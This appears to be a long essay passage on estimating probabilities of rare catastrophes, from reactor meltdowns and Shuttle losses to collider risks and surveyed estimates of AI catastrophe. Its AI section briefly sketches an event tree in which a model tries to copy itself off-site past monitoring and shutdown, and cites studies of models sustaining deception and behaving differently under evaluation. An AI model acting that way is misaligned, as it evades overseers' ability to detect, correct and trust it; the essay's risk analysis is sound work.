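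Even a direct match with observations can't prove a model true, as the historian of science Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994). Two errors may cancel out, and different models may fit the same data equally well, as the equations with and without a tipping point did for the Atlantic overturning circulation. A match only raises confidence in a model to some degree.

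### The rule of three

A record with no accidents doesn't show that the risk is zero, but it limits how large the risk can be. Suppose an accident has the same probability p every year, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance of n years without an accident is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The chance of seeing no events in n independent trials, each with probability p, is about 5 percent when p is 3/n and lower when p is larger. Statisticians therefore treat 3/n as a 95 percent upper limit on p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided n is above 30. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can conclude only that the risk is probably below 1 percent.

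To confirm a core damage frequency of one in 100,000 this way, engineers would need 300,000 reactor-years without an accident. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju 2014) cites a worldwide total of 15,247 reactor-years by the end of 2012. With just over 400 reactors running, the total is now about 21,000 and will take roughly 700 more years to reach 300,000.

An accident-free record is even less useful for telling a small risk from a tiny one. The chance of no accidents in 15,000 reactor-years is 86 percent if the average frequency is one per 100,000 reactor-years and 99.9 percent if it is one per 10 million. If an analyst initially considered the two frequencies equally likely, this record would lower the probability of the higher one only to 46 percent and raise that of the lower one to 54 percent.

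The rule gives an upper limit, not a best estimate, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when analysts multiply these limits. Suppose each of two independent safety trains has passed 1,000 tests without failing. The upper limit on each train's probability of failure is 0.003, and the product is 9 in a million. With uniform priors, the probability that both trains fail has less than a 1 percent chance of exceeding that product, while each separate limit has a 5 percent chance of being too low.

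### Reactor accidents and calculated frequencies

Several reactor accidents have occurred, so researchers can compare their observed frequency with the frequencies that analysts calculate from component failures and human errors, but they first have to decide which accidents count.

Raju counted eight commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel melted: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986), Greifswald in East Germany (1989) and three at Fukushima (2011). *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) leaves out Saint-Laurent and Greifswald, which gives five. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett) leaves out the same reactors and counts Fukushima as one accident because it had a single cause, which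 gives three.

The table applies each count to the 15,247 reactor-years. The last column gives the probability of at least that many accidents if the true frequency were one per 10,000 reactor-years, the maximum that international guidelines allow for older plants.

| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years per accident | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, each Fukushima reactor separately | 8 | 1,900 | 0.02% |
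| All, Fukushima once | 6 | 2,500 | 0.5% |
| Major accidents, each Fukushima reactor separately | 5 | 3,000 | 2% |
| Major accidents, Fukushima once | 3 | 5,100 | 20% |

Raju says that counting Fukushima once is incorrect because each of its reactors contributed to the total operating time. That is right for estimating the average frequency, but the last column assumes that accidents are independent. One tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, so only the second and fourth rows are a fair test. Whether the record contradicts a frequency of one in 10,000 therefore depends largely on whether the partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent and Greifswald count. A frequency of one in 100,000, the guideline for new plants, would be hard to reconcile with any of the counts, since even three accidents would have had a chance of only about 1 in 2,000.

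Raju mainly challenged the much lower figures that manufacturers publish for new designs. The French company Areva put the core damage frequency of its EPR reactor at about 7 in 10 million, roughly 740 times below the average in the first row. Starting from a uniform prior, Raju calculated a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ that the true frequency was that low. When he assumed that safety improved exponentially as the industry gained experience, the probability rose to 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, or to 10⁻¹¹ if Fukushima is counted as one accident.

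These tiny probabilities are less decisive than they look because they depend on two assumptions. None of the eight reactors was an EPR, so the calculation applies to the EPR only if new designs resemble old ones. Raju's prior also limited the total improvement in safety to a factor of 50. With that limit, the accident record makes a 740-fold improvement almost impossible, however safe the new design is. Raju acknowledges that a wider prior would give more weight to rapid recent progress. His analysis is strong evidence that the world's reactors have not been as safe as manufacturers claim new ones are, but it can't show how safe the new ones are. Areva's figure remains untested, since operating experience can't confirm it for centuries.

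Benjamin and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using the 1975 Reactor Safety Study's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, happened in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is four times the estimated rate. The first two happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, or ten times the estimated rate. The study had not allowed for the poor control-room instruments that contributed to the Three Mile Island accident, and risk analysts did not yet model the kind of wrong actions that Chernobyl's operators took. Only Fukushima came from a risk the analysts already knew about, and one accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the estimated rate. With so few accidents, this agreement could be luck, but it suggests that the larger errors came from what the analysts had left out.

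### Learning from near misses

Near misses are much more common than accidents. For each one, analysts estimate the probability that further equipment failures or operator mistakes would have led to core damage. They add up these probabilities and divide by the number of reactor-years. Suppose a group of plants has 20 near misses in 2,000 reactor-years, each with a 1 in 100 chance of leading to core damage. The estimated core damage frequency is 20 × 0.01 / 2,000, or 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

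Wheatley and colleagues used this method to find out whether safety had improved. Their estimate for American plants fell by two orders of magnitude after Three Mile Island, and averages about one in 17,000 for the years since 1980. They conclude that the record supports current PSA figures for American plants, which are below one in 10,000. For Eastern Europe, the historical estimate was about one in 2,000 even without Chernobyl, though they expect safety there has improved since. For Japan, South Korea and India together, it was about one in 7,000 without the events of March 2011 and one in 740 with them.

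A near-miss study uses far more data than a count of meltdowns, but it is not fully independent of the models it tests. The American probabilities come from the NRC's plant models. For other countries, Wheatley and colleagues converted ratings on an international severity scale into rough probabilities. If the plant models understate how easily a fault can spread, both the PSA and the near-miss estimate will be too low.

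Analysts can use near misses to find what a model has left out. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models omitted 30 percent of the significant near misses at American nuclear plants between 2000 and 2010. Analysts can add the missing accident sequences once they have seen them, but they can't know how many have yet to appear.

### The Space Shuttle's early flights

NASA's Space Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger broke apart in January 1986. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one Shuttle.

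Twenty-four safe flights could not support such a figure. If p is the chance of losing a flight, setting (1 − p)²⁴ equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit of 12 percent, so the record was compatible with losing one flight in nine. Other evidence pointed to a high risk. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Hot gas had also eroded the seals in the Shuttle's boosters on several flights. NASA officials took those flights' safe return as evidence that the erosion was acceptable, but Feynman regarded the erosion as a warning, because the designers had not expected any.

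After 30 years of shuttle flights, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's latest risk model to recalculate the risk at earlier points in the programme. Benjamin and colleagues report that the result for the first flight was 1 in 12. In 1982, a consultancy had used engineering judgment to estimate the risk at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. That estimate was 80 to 800 times too low, and the managers' figure was about 8,000 times too low.

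The hindsight figures are also estimates. collectSPACE, a space news site, reported slightly higher figures from NASA's safety office: a risk of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. If these are right, NASA had only about a 7 percent chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, as it did. NASA may have been lucky, or the analysts may have overestimated the early risk because they knew about the later accidents.

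Benjamin and colleagues took the hindsight model and reduced the risks from booster failure and falling debris, which caused the Challenger and Columbia accidents, to values that analysts might have used before those accidents. The calculated risk for the 25th flight was then about a fifth of the full hindsight figure. A detailed assessment would therefore have removed most of the managers' error but still understated the risk. Engineers already knew that the seals could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter, but they had underestimated both dangers.

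Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights. It then dropped in steps as the causes of accidents became known, and sometimes rose. For example, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, more debris hit the orbiter and the estimated risk increased by about 80 percent. The rule of three assumes a constant risk, so when the risk changes, even a long string of successes can be a poor guide to the next flight.

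New rockets are generally much less reliable than their long-term records suggest. Benjamin and colleagues found that 28 percent of early launches failed, compared with 7 percent of all launches, across 19 rocket families that first flew between 1957 and 1998. They propose adding a margin to the calculated risk of any new system. In a 2014 version of their paper, they suggest no margin after 125 flights, but a margin of up to nine times the calculated risk for a new technology developed under extreme time pressure. This scale comes mostly from launch records, but an analyst has to judge where a system falls on it.

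### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

A margin of this kind allows for dangers that a model omits or underrates. An argument for safety can also fail because of a wrong theory or a slip in the arithmetic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a published risk figure is really the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The overall probability is

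P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is. The second is the same product for a flawed argument.

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk is also one in a thousand:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

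The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term. The same correction would have made almost no difference if the report had put the risk at 10 percent. The correction therefore matters much more for collider accidents and new reactor designs than for the 7 percent chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5 K.

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues looked at how often researchers make mistakes. Journals in one large medical database had retracted about 6 of every 100,000 papers, but the estimated number, based on a statistical model, would be between 100 and 1,000 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*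 contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

Models and theories fail too. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left out the contribution of one form of lithium, so they expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it from within.

These examples suggest that a one-in-a-thousand chance of some error is a modest assumption. However, many errors don't affect a paper's conclusion, and the formula also needs the risk if the argument is flawed, which error rates don't provide. If that risk were 1 in 10, the answer in the example would be 1 in 10,000. If it were one in a million, the answer would be 2 in a billion. The corrected figure depends almost entirely on a judgment supported by hardly any evidence.

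### Two particle colliders

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. A safety study for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York considered whether the collider could create "strange matter" that would convert all other matter it touched into more strange matter. The study put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, far above the calculated risk.

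Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would create dangerous black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three reasons for thinking it safe. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate. Even if they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have created some that stopped inside the Earth, and the Earth has survived. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter, or those created by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

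The three arguments together are much more reliable than any one alone. If two arguments are independent and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In practice the arguments share some physics, so the gain is smaller.

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability in their analysis, but Mangano later spoke of figures below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A number that small has the same effect as zero in the formula, so the whole estimate comes from the chance of a flaw.

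Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of destroying the Earth would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

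The demand for a justification is reasonable, but a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The study for the New York collider contained a flaw that went unnoticed for the first five years of operation. When researchers corrected it, the upper limit on the risk fell from 2 in a billion to 1 in a trillion per year. Someone who doubts the safety argument has to rely on a prior for the risk, and a physicist might choose one far below 0.15 percent.

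### When survival is weak evidence

The flaw was to treat the Earth's survival as enough to show that energetic collisions are safe. Cosmic rays have caused such collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. But as Ord and colleagues recount, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had been destroyed.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that collisions are harmless and that they have destroyed 99 percent of planets like the Earth by now. An ordinary application of Bayes' rule uses likelihoods of 1 and 0.01 for the Earth's survival, which lowers the probability of the dangerous possibility from 50 percent to about 1 percent. But in both cases, every observer is on a planet that has survived. If the calculation instead uses the likelihood that an observer finds their planet intact, that likelihood is 1 in both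 cases, and the probability stays at 50 percent. Philosophers disagree about which calculation is right for this problem, which is known as an observer selection effect.

The Earth's survival is weak evidence that planet-destroying disasters are rare, because nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the Earth's age. If such disasters were common, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, before many disasters had happened. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that disasters are rare. Their limit of one in a trillion depends on this reasoning and on a model of when planets formed, and either could be wrong.

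The effect also weakens the rule of three for human extinction. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, so the rule gives an upper limit of one in 100,000 per year for extinction from natural causes. The true risk might be higher, because nobody would be alive to observe a record that included our extinction. Records of reactor accidents and Shuttle flights don't have this problem, since people are still alive to record the accidents. The the dense stars in the black-hole argument don't have it either, because people could still observe the sky if some of those stars had disappeared.

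### Asteroid impacts

Asteroid impacts are the best case for estimating the frequency of a catastrophe that nobody has seen. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extend the relation between their energy and frequency to larger ones. Small and large asteroids obey the same laws of motion, and neither governments nor changes in behaviour affect how often they arrive. Ord and colleagues cite an expert estimate of about one in a billion per year for a large impact.

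The extrapolation still depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose impacts of a certain energy happen once a century, and the frequency of more energetic ones is proportional to their energy raised to the power −0.9. An impact with a million times the energy would then happen about once in 25 million years. With a power of −0.8 the interval would be about 6 million years, and with −1 it would be 100 million. Astronomers can also count large asteroids with telescopes before any of them hits, an advantage that epidemiologists extrapolating from past pandemics don't have.

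The size of impact needed to cause a global catastrophe is harder to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how scientists use data from nuclear tests and physical assumptions to calculate how much dust would darken the sky long enough for farming to collapse. In the example, if the true threshold were a tenth of the assumed energy, catastrophic impacts would be eight times as frequent. How many people would then starve also depends on food stocks and trade, which scientists can't predict from physics.

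### Scoring forecasts of rare events

When nobody can test a probability directly, people may look at the forecaster's record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this fails for rare events. To show it, they calculate how many forecasts it would take to be 95 percent sure that one forecaster gets a better score than another. The first always reports the true probability. The second does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so an event with a one-in-a-million chance gets 1 percent. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

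The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The second forecaster's minimum probability is ε, here 0.01. Only a fraction ε of the events have probabilities below ε, and for those the first forecaster's average advantage is also of order ε, so the advantage across all events is of order ε², or 0.0001. Luck makes the average score over N forecasts vary by about √(0.1/N). For this variation to be much smaller than 0.0001, N has to be of order 1/ε⁴, or about a hundred million. With the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, N has to be about a trillion.

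The result depends heavily on the design of the contest. The two forecasters predict different events, so luck affects their scores separately. If they predicted the same events, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. An evaluator who looked only at events with a probability below 1 percent, the only ones the forecasters disagree about, would need about a thousand. If the events were so rare that none occurred, then by the rule of three, 300 forecasts of 1 percent would be enough to expose the exaggeration.

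A tendency to overstate rare risks is therefore detectable in principle, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor say. Their conclusion about extinction still holds for another reason they give. Nobody has a record of 300 comparable forecasts, and skill at predicting elections or wars may not carry over to extinction.

Computer models' estimates of very rare accidents are also hard to test against experience. To reject a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year in favour of one in 100,000, a regulator would need about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident at similar plants. But the same model also predicts how often pumps fail and near misses occur, and engineers can check those predictions within a few years. Accurate predictions would support the core damage frequency only if the model included the sequences of events that actually lead to accidents. Before Three Mile Island,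 analysts could have estimated every pump failure rate correctly and still left out the control-room instruments that misled the operators.

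## What models add to expert judgment, and whether AI catastrophe estimates have it

A model still depends on the judgments that go into it, but it can give people better reasons to trust the result. Estimates from climate science, reactor safety and epidemiology show five ways it can do this.

- Parts that can be tested separately. Engineers can count pump failures even though they have very few meltdowns to count.
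- Physical limits. Water that rises near Antarctica must sink somewhere, and a positive feedback parameter would mean an unstable climate.
- Visible assumptions. Anyone who knows which prior or beta factor the analysts used can object to it.
- Sensitivity tests. Changing the prior raised the top of the 2020 range for S by 1 K, so people who disagree about the prior know how much depends on it.
- Evidence that brings different priors together. With all the evidence included, two very different priors for S gave medians only 0.4 K apart.

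A few AI catastrophe estimates have a published model behind them, but most, including Hubinger's 10 percent, are single numbers without one, so they have none of these advantages.

### Carlsmith's chain and Bates's simulation

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the path to an AI catastrophe by 2070 into a chain of six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier steps had happened. Multiplying Carlsmith's numbers gave a probability of about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised this to about 10 percent, but Bates found no account of which steps had changed. Bates also found ten reviews in which other people put their own numbers into the chain, but none of them proposed a substantially different chain.

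Bates adapted the chain to estimate the risk from an out-of-control AI once someone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The numbers came from a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, of whom 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert.

| Step, if the earlier steps have happened | All 42 | The 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
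| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI gets the means to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower humanity permanently | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
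| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct answer to the whole question | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The chain shows where people disagree, which a single number can't do. Experts and others differ most on whether humans could stop an AI that had begun to gain power. Replacing the others' estimate for this step with the experts' 75.9 percent raises the others' product from 18.7 to 24.9 percent. The step therefore accounts for a little over half of the gap between the two products, whereas Bates thinks it explains almost all of it.

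Bates then simulated the uncertainty by picking one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplying the six answers, and repeating this 5,000 times. A single low answer makes the whole product low, however high the others are. About half the simulations gave a risk below 3 percent, while about 5 percent gave a risk of 50 percent or more. The best estimate of 1.6 percent is the geometric mean of all the results.

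The geometric mean is a poor summary of how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 40 percent. The geometric mean is 2 percent, but the chance of a catastrophe is the ordinary average, about 20 percent. The Reactor Safety Study also used a geometric mean for control rods, with a similar effect. Bates acknowledges that the ordinary average of the simulations stays close to the original estimate. The simulation therefore shows how unevenly the respondents' opinions spread the risk, but it gives no reason to cut an estimate of 18.7 percent to 1.6 percent.

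Bates also warns that the method fails if answers to different steps are correlated. Suppose one respondent gives each of two steps a 90 percent probability and another gives each 10 percent. Multiplying each respondent's own answers gives 81 and 1 percent, which average 41 percent. Mixing the two respondents' answers at random before multiplying lowers the average to 25 percent. The geometric mean is 9 percent either way, so it would not reveal the problem.

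### Which inputs have data

All the numbers in the table are opinions rather than counts, although evidence could inform some steps more than others. Researchers can observe how much companies spend on AI, which bears on the incentives to build AGI, and how much access they give it to computers and money, which bears on whether it gets the means to do damage. Laboratory tests can show how current models misbehave. But nobody has seen an AI try to disempower humanity, and whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on what people value.

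A probabilistic safety assessment of AI could be more detailed than Carlsmith's analysis. The initiating event might be a model's attempt to copy itself to an outside computer. The event tree would then branch on whether monitoring software detects the attempt, whether staff believe the alarm and whether they can shut the model down. A company could measure how often some of these steps fail by staging attempts, much as plants test their pumps.

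Some relevant measurements already exist. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which models kept up deceptive behaviour 85 percent of the time, and another in which models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. An analyst can't simply insert these figures into an event tree because, as Lohn points out, experts don't know how far people in a real crisis would defer to an AI's advice, or how society would respond to deceptive models.

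A pump test is also better evidence about the pump than a laboratory test is about a future AI. Engineers test the same pump the plant would use in an accident, and the pump doesn't behave differently because it is being tested. Researchers are still investigating whether AI models that pass safety evaluations behave differently when conditions change. The people in the event tree are just as hard to model. At Halden, every crew failed to close a valve when the indicator was wrong, and overseers who depend on an AI's own reports could be misled in a similar way.

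Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes this as a missing connection between "proximate" and "ultimate" estimates. During the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists had models that linked proximate estimates (hospital admissions and case severity) to the ultimate one (the infection fatality rate). If someone had put that rate at 10 percent instead of 1 percent, hospital data would soon have exposed the error. Researchers can measure how often current AI safety methods fail, but they have no tested model that turns this into a probability of extinction.

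The contrast is fair for the infection fatality rate, but some of the best-known model-based estimates would fail the same test, including the Imperial team's projection of 510,000 British deaths. That projection still deserved some trust because people could check important inputs to it. An AI event tree could deserve some trust for the same reason, but only for the branches that somebody had tested.

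### Physical limits and expert knowledge

According to *Expert judgment in climate science* (Majszak and Jebeile, 2023), climate scientists often trust their own judgment at least as much as their models. They use their judgment to choose simplified formulas for clouds, to decide which observations a model should be adjusted to match, and to widen the ranges a set of models produces. They can justify relying on it because an expert can consider ancient climates, theory and several models together, while any one model contains only what its builders put into it.

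Nobody can fully trace how an expert reached an answer, because experts use not only theory but also intuition, their own values and practical skills they can't put into words. Majszak and Jebeile think this process is probably even harder to inspect than a computer simulation. They therefore justify expert judgment by the expert's background and record. Training and experience rule out wild guesses and physically impossible answers, and a history of successful judgments is a reason to trust the next one.

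The weak point is their definition of success. A judgment succeeds if it fills a gap in knowledge with a relevant answer that fits what the expert currently knows, even if that answer is false. By that standard, the scientists who saw almost no danger of an Atlantic collapse and those who put the probability above 40 percent could all have succeeded, so a record of such successes would not show whose probabilities to believe. Cooke's seed questions set a stricter standard because they have known answers.

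AI researchers also have relevant knowledge of how to train models, how models fail in tests and how companies use them. But none of them has dealt with an AI far more capable than people, and no established theory excludes either a very low or a very high probability of catastrophe. Carlsmith's chain multiplies six probabilities, and the main limit on the result is arithmetic, since the product can't exceed the smallest of them.

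### Assumptions that nobody can trace

The assumptions in a large climate model are less visible than the list at the start of this section suggests. The philosopher Eric Winsberg has argued that nobody can separate these assumptions from the probabilities that climate scientists publish. He is arguing against Richard Jeffrey, who held in 1956 that scientists should only assign probabilities and leave value judgments to the people who act on those probabilities.

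In *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, Parker reconstructs Winsberg's argument. Scientists calculate climate probabilities from the spread of results in today's models. That spread depends on choices modellers made over decades, such as which process to add next and how to represent it. Evidence alone often did not settle these choices, so social values did. For example, modellers may have worked hardest on surface temperature and droughts because these matter more to society than air pressure at high altitude. To correct for such influences, an expert would have to know how every choice affected the result. No expert can know this, because many people made the choices and the effect of each depends on the others.

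Parker agrees that evidence often leaves modellers with a choice, but thinks practical reasons frequently decide it. A team may add a process because it already has the code, its members understand that process best, or a leading group has added it. Parker therefore thinks Winsberg exaggerates the influence of social values.

Parker's objection is convincing about values, but it doesn't make the models more transparent. A choice modellers made because the code was ready is as hard to trace as one they made for moral reasons. Researchers can partly address this by running the same equations with different parameter values and by comparing models that use different equations. *Expert judgement and uncertainty quantification for climate change* also recommends combining models with expert judgment through a formal, reproducible method. None of these methods reveals a choice that every model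 shares.

The simple AI models have an advantage in transparency. Bates published the spreadsheet, so anyone can see the six numbers and how they combine. Even small oddities are easy to find. For instance, Bates changed answers of 100 percent to 99 percent, so a respondent who wrote 99.9 percent counted as more certain than one who wrote 100. But the spreadsheet doesn't show what evidence led one respondent to write 60 percent and another 5.

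### How much disagreement remains

Bates also ran sensitivity tests. About half the original simulations gave a risk below 3 percent. That share fell to between 35 and 40 percent when Bates used only the experts' answers, or adjusted numbers from Carlsmith and his reviewers. These tests show how much the result depends on whose opinions are used, but they can't show which opinions are right.

Bates also tried to test whether the chain has too many steps. People may give a moderately high probability to any step they are asked about, in which case each extra step lowers the total. Six steps at 80 percent give 26 percent, while twelve give 7 percent. Bates merged some of the steps by multiplying the answers people had already given. The geometric mean hardly changed, but this way of merging leaves it the same apart from chance variation. A better test would ask new respondents about the merged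 steps directly. The direct question about the whole chain comes closer to this, and its average of 23.2 percent is not far from the product of 18.7 percent, although the same people answered both.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament on existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* calls it the best exercise of its kind so far. The participants included AI experts and superforecasters, who have training and strong records in forecasting. The table gives their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

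| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Almost zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The high estimate among experts is at least a hundred times the low one among superforecasters. By comparison, the choice of prior and the other plausible changes in the 2020 assessment moved the chance that S exceeds 4.5 K from 7 to 18 percent, a factor of less than three.

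The two comparisons differ somewhat, because the climate figures come from one team varying its own assumptions, while the tournament figures come from opposite ends of two groups. The medians of the two groups differ by a factor of eight. Climate researchers also disagree with each other more than one team's tests suggest, as Lewis's much lower estimate of S showed.

Scientists' estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred or more where evidence is thin. The reactor experts' estimates for a steam explosion, for example, differed by a factor of 1,000 or more. But those experts disagreed about one input to one kind of accident, and engineers could still estimate much of the core damage frequency from records. Participants in the AI tournament disagreed about the overall risk.

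Participants had months to exchange arguments and were paid to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. A follow-up study compared people who were concerned about AI with sceptics, whose probabilities differed by a factor of 250. Some gap was inevitable because the study grouped people by their views, but their reasons are informative. Lohn reports that the concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Researchers can use satellite data to narrow a disagreement about clouds, but they have no comparable measurement for deciding how far to trust a long argument.

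### Probabilities that hold only inside the model

Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, warn against treating frequencies in a simulation as probabilities in the real world. "Model-land" is their name for an imaginary world in which the model is perfect. Anyone who presents a model's output at face value is in effect making an expert judgment that the model has the right structure. The model can't give the probability of what they call a "Big Surprise", an important event it can't simulate. For example, many central banks' economic models had no financial sector before the 2007–08 crisis, so they may have been unable to simulate a banking collapse.

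They describe two ways out. For "weather-like" tasks, forecasters can make hundreds of predictions and compare them with what happened. For "climate-like" tasks, such as forecasting the temperature in 2100, there may be only one outcome, and it comes too late. Experts then have to judge how the model relates to reality, based on how well it simulates the past and on its known faults. In her slides, also titled *Escape from Model Land*, Thompson (2025) likewise says that confidence in models that extrapolate from assumptions depends on expert judgment of those assumptions.

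The IPCC made such a judgment in 2013. Climate models gave a 90 percent range for global temperature in 2100, but the panel judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. This raised the chance of a result outside the range from 10 percent to about a third.

Bates's main conclusion is a probability from model-land. About half the simulations gave a risk below 3 percent, and Bates concludes that the real risk is more likely than not that low. This follows only if the survey answers represent the real possibilities and the chain has the right form. Bates acknowledges that the chain assumes only one AGI. If there were 20, each with an independent 1.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 28 percent. The systems' risks would not be independent, but the example shows how much the estimate depends on the form of the model.

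Someone estimating the risk of AI catastrophe could widen the range to allow for such errors, as the IPCC did. But the IPCC knew how well its models had reproduced more than a century of temperatures. There is no similar record to show how large a correction to Carlsmith's chain of probabilities should be.

### Whether governments can use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of possible risks and help even if the risk from AI is negligible. They would reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk.

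Their opponents can reply that this last claim is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, just without a number. Any policy on AI depends on some view of how large the danger is, and people understand words such as "unlikely" or "serious" very differently. A stated probability at least lets others see the disagreement, and it can become more useful over time. Suppose two people put the risk at 10 percent and 0.1 percent, and each says in advance how the estimate would change if an AI-assisted attack shut down a country's power grid. If such an attack happens, or many years pass without one, both have to explain their estimates. Their forecasts of nearer events also show who understands AI progress better.

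This is a good case for publishing probabilities, but a weaker one for basing laws on them. Numbers can be as ambiguous as words. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent, which baffled experts. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build a track record on them, but they don't treat these forecasts as evidence of skill at forecasting extinction.

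The two sides agree on some points. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to publish their evidence and methods, and they praise the 2022 tournament for doing so. But they found that the participants' explanations were mostly speculation about how AI might or might not kill people, with no quantitative models.

In an essay, Cosmos Institute says estimates that range from 0 to 99 percent are about as useful as no number. It notes that governments prepare for pandemics without a single headline probability. They fund several approaches, start with cheap measures they can reverse, and set thresholds for observable harm. Governments can do the same for AI, but they still have to decide how to divide money between AI and pandemics. Researchers can at least estimate a rough yearly chance of a severe pandemic, based partly on past outbreaks.

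### How the starting description affects the answer

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* attributes the unreliability of these estimates to a lack of evidence and theory. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay published in February 2026, makes a more general argument that would apply even to a perfect reasoner. It calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks give similar values for it from the same evidence. The probability of an asteroid impact is canonical because observations of orbits bear directly on it.

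The essay contrasts two descriptions of advanced AI. Nick Bostrom has compared building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive today will eventually die. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, answered with a parable in which AI is an approaching asteroid. A future that is simple to state in one description may be complicated to state in the other. If people give simpler explanations higher priors, as many philosophers and statisticians recommend, their choice of description can determine which futures they consider likely.

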